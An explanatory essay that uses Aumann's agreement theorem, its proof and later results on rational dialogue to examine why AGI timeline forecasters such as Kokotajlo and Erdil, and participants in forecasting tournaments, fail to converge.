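# Aumann's agreement theorem and why AGI timeline forecasters do not converge

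## What is an AGI timeline, and why is lasting disagreement about it a puzzle?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most purely cognitive work at least as well as people. An AGI timeline is one person's probability distribution over the date at which such AI arrives. A number of researchers publish their timelines, revise them every few months and argue about them in public, yet the dates they favour are still many years apart. This is puzzling because of a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Under its assumptions, two people must assign the same probability to an event if they know each other's probabilities, know that they know them, and so on. If forecasters keep disagreeing, at least one of the assumptions must not hold for them.

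### A probability spread over dates

People usually quote a timeline as a single year, which hides most of it. Daniel Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is one of the authors of the scenario *AI 2027*. Early in 2026 he gave a full distribution for the arrival of AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Split by American presidential terms, it looked like this:

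| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | 100% |

Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AGI was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by the end of that year. His median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who heard only "2030" would probably have assumed a margin of a year or two and missed the 25% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2037.

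Such numbers come partly from extrapolating trends. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their preferred method starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Going from 2 − 1 = 1 to 20 − 1 = 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028. After a correction, staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives late 2027.

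None of those inputs is certain, so the forecasters put a distribution on each and run their model many times to get a spread of dates. They then adjust the results by hand, so even a timeline based on a detailed model depends partly on judgement. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

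A timeline also needs an end point, and people choose different ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six that people might have in mind, from the first system with some given set of abilities to the moment when human decisions can no longer change the course of events. The AI Futures Project separates a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, from Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best experts at virtually everything, and uses "AGI" for the second. Since August 2026 it has also forecast on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows the technology down.

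### Two forecasters, with dates

Forecasts in this field go out of date within months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A much larger shift came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65%. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's distribution had given roughly the same milestone a 28% chance by January 2029, a deadline one year later.

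Of the fifteen timelines in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a chart that runs to April 2026, Kokotajlo's is the shortest and Ege Erdil's the longest. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could fully automate remote work, or around 2045, and remarked that most people would find even that aggressive.

The newest figures for both men come from a conversation on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released on 27 November 2026. Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a median of 2040 for full automation, about five years earlier than his median in April 2025. Patel summarized Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo himself was a little less definite, saying that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely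 than not in 2027 but might slip to 2028 or 2029.

Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave a probability for what Patel describes as an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI and produces systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. (In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years.) Erdil's estimate is compatible with a median of 2040, which still allows a substantial chance of a much earlier date. Because he also takes the next three years seriously, the medians alone make their disagreement look larger than it is.

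### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

An AGI timeline gives, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. Kokotajlo's figures from early 2026 imply a 63 to 76% chance that it will have arrived by 2035, a range because 2035 falls inside the third period of his forecast. Erdil's median of 2040 implies a chance below 50% for a similar but not identical milestone. Aumann's theorem is about single events, such as AGI arriving by 2035.

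The theory of how such a probability ought to change has two basic terms. A prior is the set of probabilities that a person assigns before taking account of their own particular information. A posterior is what they hold afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)].

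This example applies Bayes' rule to invented numbers. Let H be "AGI by 2035", and let E be a credible report that a leading laboratory's progress has doubled in speed. Ana starts with a 40% chance of H. She thinks E would have a 60% chance of appearing by now if H is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. When the report appears, she updates. The top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The bottom adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to that, making 0.36. Her posterior is 0.24 ÷ 0.36, or 67%.

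Ben agrees with Ana about how strongly the report supports H, but his prior was 10%, so he gets 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18) = 25%. Both raised their estimates by the same rule, yet the gap between them grew from 30 percentage points to 42. The report is three times as likely under H as under not-H, so it multiplies both people's odds by three. Ana goes from 2:3 to 2:1 and Ben from 1:9 to 1:3, so her odds are still six times his. Evidence whose weight they agree on never changes that ratio, and it can bring their percentages together only by accumulating until both are close to 0 or close to 100.

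In a second version of the story, Ana and Ben both start at 40%, and both reach 67% after reading the report. But Ben has also seen an unpublished study in which AI systems stall on ordinary office work, a result half as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it is not. His odds fall from 2:1 to 1:1, so he says 50% while Ana says 67%. Ben can close this gap by showing Ana the study, which brings her to 50% too. She may not even need to see it. If she knows Ben's prior and that he has read the report, she can infer from his 50% that he has seen other evidence that halved his odds.

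The 60% and the 20% in the example also come from the prior, which in the formal theory covers both the hypotheses and how likely each possible observation is under each of them. Two people can therefore read the same document and disagree about what it is evidence of. This happened in November 2026, when METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. An observation that unlikely under a model is a good reason to doubt the model if a rival model made it more likely, and they moved their dates sharply.

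Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings and had read the new forecast, but drew a different conclusion in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli argues that METR's numbers concern the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. They think that step depends on outside factors such as gathering data in other fields. The METR findings are about as likely whether or not that step is hard, so by Bayes' rule they barely change the odds that it is.

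The passing of time without AGI is also evidence. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of AGI before January 2029. If that date passes without AGI, the remaining probabilities have to be divided by 0.72 so that they add up to 100% again. The chance of arrival in the following four years then rises from 35% to about 49%, and the chance of a date after January 2037 rises from 24% to 33%. These later dates become more likely even if nobody has changed their mind about how AI works.

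### The puzzle

Disagreement among experts is common and usually easy to explain. They may want different outcomes, mean different things by the same words, or not have heard each other's arguments. These explanations apply less well to AGI timeline forecasters. Once they fix a definition, AGI either arrives by 2035 or it does not, and what anyone wants has no bearing on the probability. They state that probability as a number, and they read and reply to each other's essays and models.

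Kokotajlo and Erdil could even explain their disagreement in a few sentences. Both described a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems with a fixed stock of computing power and data keep finding better ways to use it, each gain making the next one easier, until years of progress happen in months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this a high probability over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks progress will more likely than not accelerate a great deal once AI research is fully automated. They heard each other out, and Patel still reported two different numbers at the end. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan on either number, which may well be the right view for deciding what to do. But their disagreement is still a puzzle, because the theorem allows no gap at all, and the gap between 20% and more than 50% is wide.

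These forecasters sometimes take one another's opinions into account. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months, longer than the surveys suggested, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had the impression that it was longer. He treated their judgement as evidence, much as Ana could treat Ben's 50% as a sign of something he had seen. Yet a reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own forecasts had not moved closer together. Mowshowitz, after going through the November forecast, still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

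If another careful person's probability is evidence, then learning it should change one's own, and learning how they responded to that change should change it again. Aumann's theorem shows that for ideal reasoners this process must end at a single shared probability. Ideal reasoners meet three conditions. They have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities given the same information. Their posteriors are common knowledge, which requires more than having read each other's figures, since each must know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. And they have unbounded computation, so they can work out everything that follows from what they know. Because the theorem is mathematical, disagreement among forecasters can't refute it. If two forecasters hold different probabilities for the same event, at least one of these conditions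 is false of them.

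## What does Aumann's theorem say, and why is it true?

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal, even if they are based on quite different information. The proof takes up a few lines of a four-page paper, and Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial once one has the right framework. Most of the effort goes into that framework, which describes a person's knowledge as the set of possibilities the person has not ruled out. This gives an exact meaning to the endless regress of "she knows that he knows that she knows".

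### Knowing each other's figures is not enough

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) uses an example with nine possibilities, which can be pictured as a card game. A dealer draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, at random. Each card is a state, meaning a complete description of one way things might be. The two players, Ana and Ben, share a prior P that gives every state a probability of 1/9. An event is a set of states. Ana and Ben are interested in the event A = {3, 4}, that the card is a 3 or a 4.

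Neither of them sees the card. The dealer tells Ana only which of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains it. He tells Ben only which of the sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. These two lists are their information partitions, and each set is a cell. Suppose the card is 1. Ana knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, and one of those three is in A, so her posterior is 1/3. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of those four are in A, so his posterior is 1/2.

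In this framework, a person knows something if it is true in every state of their cell. Ana knows that Ben's posterior is 1/2 because cards 1, 2 and 3 would all put him in the same cell. Ben knows that Ana's posterior is 1/3 because it would be the same with card 4, when her cell would be {4, 5, 6}, which also has one card out of three in A. So before anyone speaks, both players know both posteriors, and these differ even though neither player has made a mistake.

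If the theorem required only that people know each other's posteriors, this game would be a counterexample. Aumann made the same point with a four-state example. Ana and Ben know each other's posteriors but lack a higher level of knowledge, because Ben does not know that Ana knows his. Ben cannot rule out card 4. If the card were 4, Ana would be in {4, 5, 6} and could not rule out that Ben was in {5, 6, 7, 8} with a posterior of 0.

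### Common knowledge as a set of states

Aumann's definition replaces the infinite list of "knows that" statements with a single set. The set begins as Ana's cell, {1, 2, 3}. It expands to include every cell of Ben's that shares a state with it, then every cell of Ana's that shares a state with the result, and so on until nothing new comes in. Each step covers one more "knows that". In the card game, Ben's cells bring in 4, Ana's bring in 5 and 6, Ben's bring in 7 and 8, and Ana's bring in 9, so the set contains all nine cards.

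The set at which the process stops is a cell of the meet, the finest partition whose cells are each made up of whole cells of Ana's partition and also of whole cells of Ben's. An event is common knowledge when it contains the entire meet cell in which the true state lies. Ana and Ben therefore have common knowledge only of things that are true of all nine cards. If Ben's partition had been {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, the process would have stopped at {1, 2, 3}, and it would have been common knowledge that the card was no higher than 3.

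### The proof

Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior for A is q1 and Ben's is q2. By the definition just given, Ana's posterior is then q1 and Ben's is q2 in every state of M.

M consists of whole cells of Ana's. Call them C1, C2 and so on up to Ck. In each of these cells her posterior is q1, so for every j from 1 to k

P(A and Cj) ÷ P(Cj) = q1, which means that P(A and Cj) = q1 × P(Cj).

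The cells do not overlap, and together they make up M. Adding the k equations therefore gives

P(A and M) = q1 × P(M), which means that P(A given M) = q1.

M also consists of whole cells of Ben's, so the same steps give P(A given M) = q2. But P(A given M) is one number, so q1 = q2.

The central step is that an average of identical numbers is that same number. Suppose M contains three of Ana's cells, with prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and her posterior for A is 40% in each. The parts of those cells that lie in A have probabilities of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.24, or 40% of M's total probability of 0.6.

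In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Cowen and Hanson give the argument without algebra. Someone who knows only that the world is somewhere in M would know that Ana has some good reason to say q1, though not what it is, and so would also settle on q1. By the same reasoning about Ben, they would settle on q2. They can't hold two different estimates based on the same information, so q1 must equal q2.

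The averaging step works for more than probabilities. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey also titled *Agreeing to Disagree*, compare it to a detective's reasoning. If he would arrest the butler whichever blood type the laboratory reported, he should arrest him without having the stain tested. A version of the theorem holds for anything that behaves in this way, including the median dates that AGI forecasters often quote. If a forecaster's median is 2030 in every cell, then in each cell at least half of the probability falls in or before 2030 and at least half in or after it, so the same is true of M. Two medians that are common knowledge must therefore be equal, provided that each distribution has only one median.

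Exact figures do not have to be common knowledge either. Cowen and Hanson note that it is enough for both people to be mutually aware that Ana's estimate is at least as high as Ben's. Ana's posteriors may vary from cell to cell within M, but their average, weighted by each cell's probability, is always P(A given M). Ben's posteriors have the same average. If Ana's posterior is never lower than Ben's in M, and the averages are equal, hers can't be higher anywhere in M either. This version matters for AGI forecasters, who may not remember each other's probabilities to the percentage point but know very well who expects AGI sooner.

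### What the proof assumes

The one-sentence statement of the theorem includes only a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors, but the proof, and any attempt to apply the theorem to people who talk to each other, relies on further assumptions.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben have the same prior | Her cells give q1 as the probability of A in M under her prior, his give q2 under his prior, and the two can differ |
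| They have the same event in mind | The sums are about two different sets of states, and nothing links the results |
| Each forms a posterior by conditioning the prior on a cell | Posteriors that contain errors or biases need not average out to P(A given M) |
| Each person's information forms a partition | Cells may overlap or leave out the true state, so their probabilities no longer add up to that of M |
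| Every cell has a prior probability above zero | The division that defines the posterior is impossible |
| The posteriors are common knowledge | A posterior can vary within M, as Ben's does in the card game |
| The partitions are common knowledge | Neither person can work out what the other's figure implies |
| Reports are honest, and both people know this | Each learns what the other claims, which may not be what the other believes |
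| Both can carry out every calculation | Each may miss things that follow from what they know |

Aumann stated the assumption about partitions explicitly and argued that it does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state includes how information reaches each person. That is true, but it requires extremely detailed states. For two AGI forecasters, a state would have to specify when AGI arrives and which papers, product demonstrations and private conversations each of them has come across. Their common prior would have to give a probability to every combination.

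Aumann's formal statement assumes that posteriors are already common knowledge. It does not mention honesty or computing power, which matter for how people could reach that point. His own answer was that two people who trust each other make their posteriors common knowledge by telling them to each other. A forecaster's posterior does not become common knowledge this way if the forecaster shades the published number to avoid sounding extreme, or if readers merely suspect it.

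Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out further assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his summary omits. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each of them updates it by conditioning, and that anyone who knows a thing knows that they know it. So the theorem doesn't cover two people who happen to have identical priors if neither is sure that the other's is the same. Other assumptions are stronger than necessary. Bonanno and Nehring report that the economist Dov Samet proved a version in which people need not be aware of what they don't know.

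Economists and philosophers dispute the common prior more than any other assumption of the theorem. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that only differences in information can justify different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect one another do disagree about probabilities. But he thought this evidence inconclusive, because people may respect each other's abilities and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

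### Why nobody has to share evidence

Aumann's result is surprising because only the posteriors have to be common knowledge, so it applies even if Ana and Ben never learn each other's evidence. Readers often take the theorem to mean that reasonable people will agree once they have shared all their evidence. That is true of people with a common prior, but it follows directly from the definition of a common prior.

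Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Both people start by thinking every bias equally likely, so after seeing h heads in n tosses, a person should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ana tosses the coin once in private and gets heads, so her probability is 2/3. Ben tosses it once and gets tails, so his is 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

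The inference is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other has made. Say both tossed four times, and Ana got three heads and Ben got one. Their figures are again 2/3 and 1/3, but Ana can't tell whether Ben's 1/3 comes from one toss or four. Aumann conceded that each might then give more weight to their own tosses, and that their figures might still differ after one exchange. But his theorem implies that if they keep exchanging figures, they will end up with the same one.

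Suppose, for example, that each person gets either one toss or four, with equal chances and independently of the other, and that both people know this. They state their probabilities at the same moment. Ana hears Ben's 1/3 and, given her own tosses, calculates a 72% chance that he tossed only once. She therefore revises her probability of heads to 55%. Ben reasons the same way and revises his to 45%. When they state these new figures, each can tell how many tosses the other made. Ben knows that Ana tossed four times, for instance, because she would have said 48% if she had tossed only once. Both conclude that the eight tosses produced four heads, and both say 50%. They would have reached the same figure by sharing all their evidence, but they told each other only their probabilities.

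People can agree without having shared all their evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben each flip a fair coin in private. Whatever they see, each gives a 50% probability that the coins match. This is common knowledge from the start, so they agree, and the theorem implies nothing further. But if they showed each other their coins, they would know whether the coins matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases exist but are rare, in the sense that almost any small change to the prior removes them. If the coins land heads 51% of the time, Ana's probability is 51% after heads and 49% after tails, so stating it exactly tells Ben how her coin landed. If she rounded to the nearest 5%, as forecasters often do, she would say 50% either way.

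The exchange also differs from bargaining because two people who start with the same estimate can move away from it. A LessWrong commentary that borrows the economists' title, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows whether they both saw the same one. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin moves to 94%, since she may have seen the other flip, whereas splitting the difference would have left him at 90%.

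### How a conversation reaches agreement

In the card game, Ana starts with a probability of 1/3 for A, and Ben starts with 1/2. They take turns stating their current probabilities for A and share nothing else.

| Turn | Speaker | Probability stated | Cards this newly rules out in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | Ben | 1/2 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | Ana | 1/3 | 4 |
| 4 | Ben | 1/3 | none |

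Ana would have said 0 if the card were above 6, so her first statement publicly excludes 7, 8 and 9. Ben already knew the card was none of these, so he stays at 1/2. He would have said 0 if the card were 5 or 6, so his statement excludes those too. Ana's second "1/3" then excludes 4, which her first did not. If the card were 4, she would have started with {4, 5, 6}, Ben's statement would have removed 5 and 6, and she would be certain of A. Ben is left with 1, 2 and 3, and he moves to 1/3.

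It is now common knowledge that the card is 1, 2 or 3. This meet cell is smaller than the original one, which contained all nine cards, and both posteriors within it are 1/3. Ana said "1/3" both times. Ben kept his figure after the first announcement but changed it to 1/3 after the second, even though an onlooker would have thought Ana had said nothing new.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that every such conversation ends in agreement if the number of states is finite and the two people receive no new information from outside. Each statement either splits at least one cell of the listener's partition or changes nothing. Cells never merge, because ideal reasoners forget nothing, and a finite set can be split only finitely many times. Once the splitting stops, each person can predict what the other will say, so the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies. Geanakoplos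 and Polemarchakis also showed that, for any number of turns, one can build an example in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures until the last step, when they agree.

*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) describes an exchange in which two people take turns stating their probability for an event: 75%, 25%, 75%, 25%, 75% and then 75%. The exchange can be modeled with a grid of 3,280 equally likely tickets, each of which makes the event true or false. One ticket is drawn, and the first speaker learns its row while the second learns its column.

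| | Column V | Column W | Column X | Column Y | Column Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 27 true, 9 false | | | | |
| **Row 2** | | 27 true | 9 false | | |
| **Row 3** | 72 false | 216 true | | | |
| **Row 4** | | | 3 true | | 1 false |
| **Row 5** | | 729 false | | 2,187 true | |

The ticket is in row 1 and column V. Every row is 75% true, so the first speaker's opening "75%" rules out nothing. Columns V, W and X are each 25% true, while a ticket in Y or Z would have made the second speaker certain, so the reply "25%" rules out only Y and Z. Row 4 then has only true tickets left and row 5 only false ones, so the first speaker's second "75%" rules out both rows. That leaves only true tickets in W and only false ones in X, so the second speaker's repeated "25%" rules out both columns. Row 3 now has only false tickets left, so the first speaker's third "75%" rules it out. The 36 tickets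 in row 1 and column V remain, and 27 of them are true, so the second speaker's estimate rises from 25% to 75%.

The 2023 paper proves that any finite sequence of stated probabilities, however erratic, can come from two ideal reasoners with a common prior, provided that once one of them claims certainty, the other agrees at once. A transcript in which two AGI forecasters keep repeating their numbers therefore does not by itself prove that either is irrational, though it may be strong evidence. In the ticket example, two-thirds of the tickets would have made the second speaker certain by the second turn, ending the disagreement, and only about 1% lead to the full run of repeated figures. One such exchange could be chance, but a field in which nearly all exchanges look like this would need another explanation.

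### Nobody can announce how the other will differ

Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that if two people share a common prior, neither can tell the other in which direction the listener's later opinion will differ from the speaker's current one. This holds at every point in a conversation, while the results so far describe only where it ends.

The proof uses the averaging step again. Let X be Ana's current posterior, Y Ben's posterior at some later time, and Z Ana's current expectation of Y. Let M now be the meet cell formed from Ana's present partition and Ben's later one. Over M, X and Y both average to P(A given M). So does Z, because it is itself an average of Y over Ana's cells. Z − X therefore averages zero over M. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana expects Ben's later posterior to be at least as high as her own current one. Then Z − X is never negative in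 M, and since it averages zero, it must be zero in every state of M. Ana's expectation of Ben's later posterior therefore equals her own current posterior.

The card game shows why the word "tell" matters. After Ana's opening "1/3", she knows that Ben will answer 1/2. But Ben doesn't know that she knows, because if she were in {4, 5, 6} she would expect an answer of 1/6 on average. Her two possible expectations are 1/6 above and 1/6 below her own figure, so the differences cancel out. Suppose she now says aloud, "I expect you to come out higher than me." Ben concludes that she must be in {1, 2, 3}, rules out card 4, and answers 1/3, the same as Ana.

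In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Aaronson uses an example to show how strange this is by ordinary standards. Alice and Bob are discussing whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. According to Aaronson, she should expect her reply to move Bob to 90% on average, though he may end up at 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Most people would guess that he might go up to 10 or 15%, out of respect for a friend. Alice had already heard Bob's 5% when she spoke, so her 90% takes account of what she learned from it. Bob's own evidence may still move him above or below 90%, but nothing said so far indicates which.

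Aaronson presents this as Alice's own expectation, which is a little too strong, since Ana in the card game expects an answer that differs from her own figure. The claim is exactly right for an onlooker who knows the prior and both partitions and has heard only the conversation. It also holds in the ticket example, where, after the first speaker says "75%", there is a two-in-three chance that the reply will be 100% and a one-in-three chance that it will be 25%, which averages 75%.

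The opinions that ideal reasoners state in turn should therefore follow an unbiased random walk, in which the possible moves up and down, each weighted by its probability, cancel out. A rise may be likelier than a fall, as in the ticket example, but then it must also be smaller on average. Real arguments don't follow this pattern. In Cowen and Hanson's illustration, John says that a passing car is six years old and Mary says three. In a real conversation, Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will still be above three, which suggests that he isn't making full use of what she told him. Aaronson's talk for high-school students, *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), makes the same point about politics. After hearing a more conservative reply, a liberal friend will almost certainly still be the more liberal of the two.

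AGI forecasters are closer to John and Mary than to the ideal. Kokotajlo could announce today that Erdil's next probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 will be lower than his own, and few people who follow the subject would bet against him. Hanson's result rules out two easy explanations. Unfinished discussion can't explain this predictability, because the result holds in the middle of a conversation as well as at its end. Neither can the steady arrival of new private information, which can keep two people from ever settling on one figure but does not make the direction of their next difference publicly predictable. For these reasons, Hanson thought his result easier to test than Aumann's, though still "far from easy", since an experimenter would have to ensure that the subjects share a prior.

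## Do AGI forecasters converge when they exchange reasons?

A strict test of the theory would need forecasters who start from a shared prior, which experimenters cannot give them. But we do have good records of what happens when people who disagree about AI spend weeks or months exchanging arguments and updating their probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two such exercises, and a small group of forecasters have been debating one another since 2023 and publishing their changes of mind.

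### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so on long-run questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments, so participants had an incentive to learn each other's views and to try to change them.

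Two questions concerned AGI. For one, forecasters estimated when a single AI system would reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a classic Atari game in at most 100 hours of play. For the other, they estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given date that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers at the end of the tournament.

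| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

After four months, superforecasters and experts were still 14 years apart on the date, and the experts' odds of AGI by 2050 were more than three times the superforecasters'.

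There was more movement within the groups. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38% over the tournament, and by 42% on the Bostrom question. Among AI experts it rose by 35% and 207%, respectively, but only nine experts answered the first question and five the second, so one person's revision could account for much of the rise. The superforecasters' figures are more reliable because they come from about thirty people. They suggest that exchanging reasons can narrow a disagreement among people with similar training and habits. But the superforecasters were converging on a date well after the experts' date, and Aumann's theorem gives no reason to expect agreement within groups but not between them.

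Participants did hear the opposing arguments. Teams that expected AGI soon pointed to the speed of recent progress, and others replied that this put too much weight on a few years. Teams that expected it late said that AI systems generalize poorly, and others answered with Gato, a DeepMind system that handled many kinds of task. Some participants also discounted the earlier dates on the forecasting site Metaculus because they thought its users were too optimistic about AI. That suspicion is reasonable, but it also let them hear a conflicting forecast without moving towards it.

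The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some participants blamed the format in comments on the announcement. One doubted that comment threads were suitable for such complicated arguments and had wanted video calls. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh. Teams had about a dozen people, most identified only by anonymous usernames. A commenter also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so changes in the spread of the experts' forecasts may partly reflect who stayed.

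Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less forgiving explanation. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were "Bayesian agents methodically sifting through elusive clues", but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. They report that those most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk. The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence, because people with different priors about AI could easily agree about next year and disagree about the next century. The overestimate is stronger evidence, because these participants had months of discussion and a reason to predict each other's numbers,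 yet still erred in a consistent direction.

A more basic difficulty is that some forecasters may not have had a settled probability to exchange. In a survey after the tournament, the 23 AI experts who replied gave a median 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a median of only 5% for the same thing by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second median could not have been lower if every expert had been consistent. At least one of them contradicted themselves, and probably several did. The superforecasters made a smaller error of the same kind, giving 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Their answers about AGI also depended on the question. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in the survey, but in the tournament they had given about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The two questions defined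 AGI differently, however.

Ana could work out from Ben's probability what he had seen, because the probability followed exactly from his evidence. A listener can infer much less from a probability that changes with the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so neither group had an obvious reason to defer to the other.

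### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute try to describe each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would shift each side's position. The institute organized one in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether limited engagement explained the tournament's result. Participants discussed the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The collaboration was not about when AGI will arrive, so it bears on timelines only indirectly, through what it shows about long, careful argument over the future of AI.

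For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who they knew would disagree. The eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to put that chance above 10%. The skeptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarized each other's position and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

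| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, lowest to highest | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, lowest to highest | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points. In odds, the concerned group's median was about 333 times the skeptical group's at the start and 208 times at the end, so most of the gap remained.

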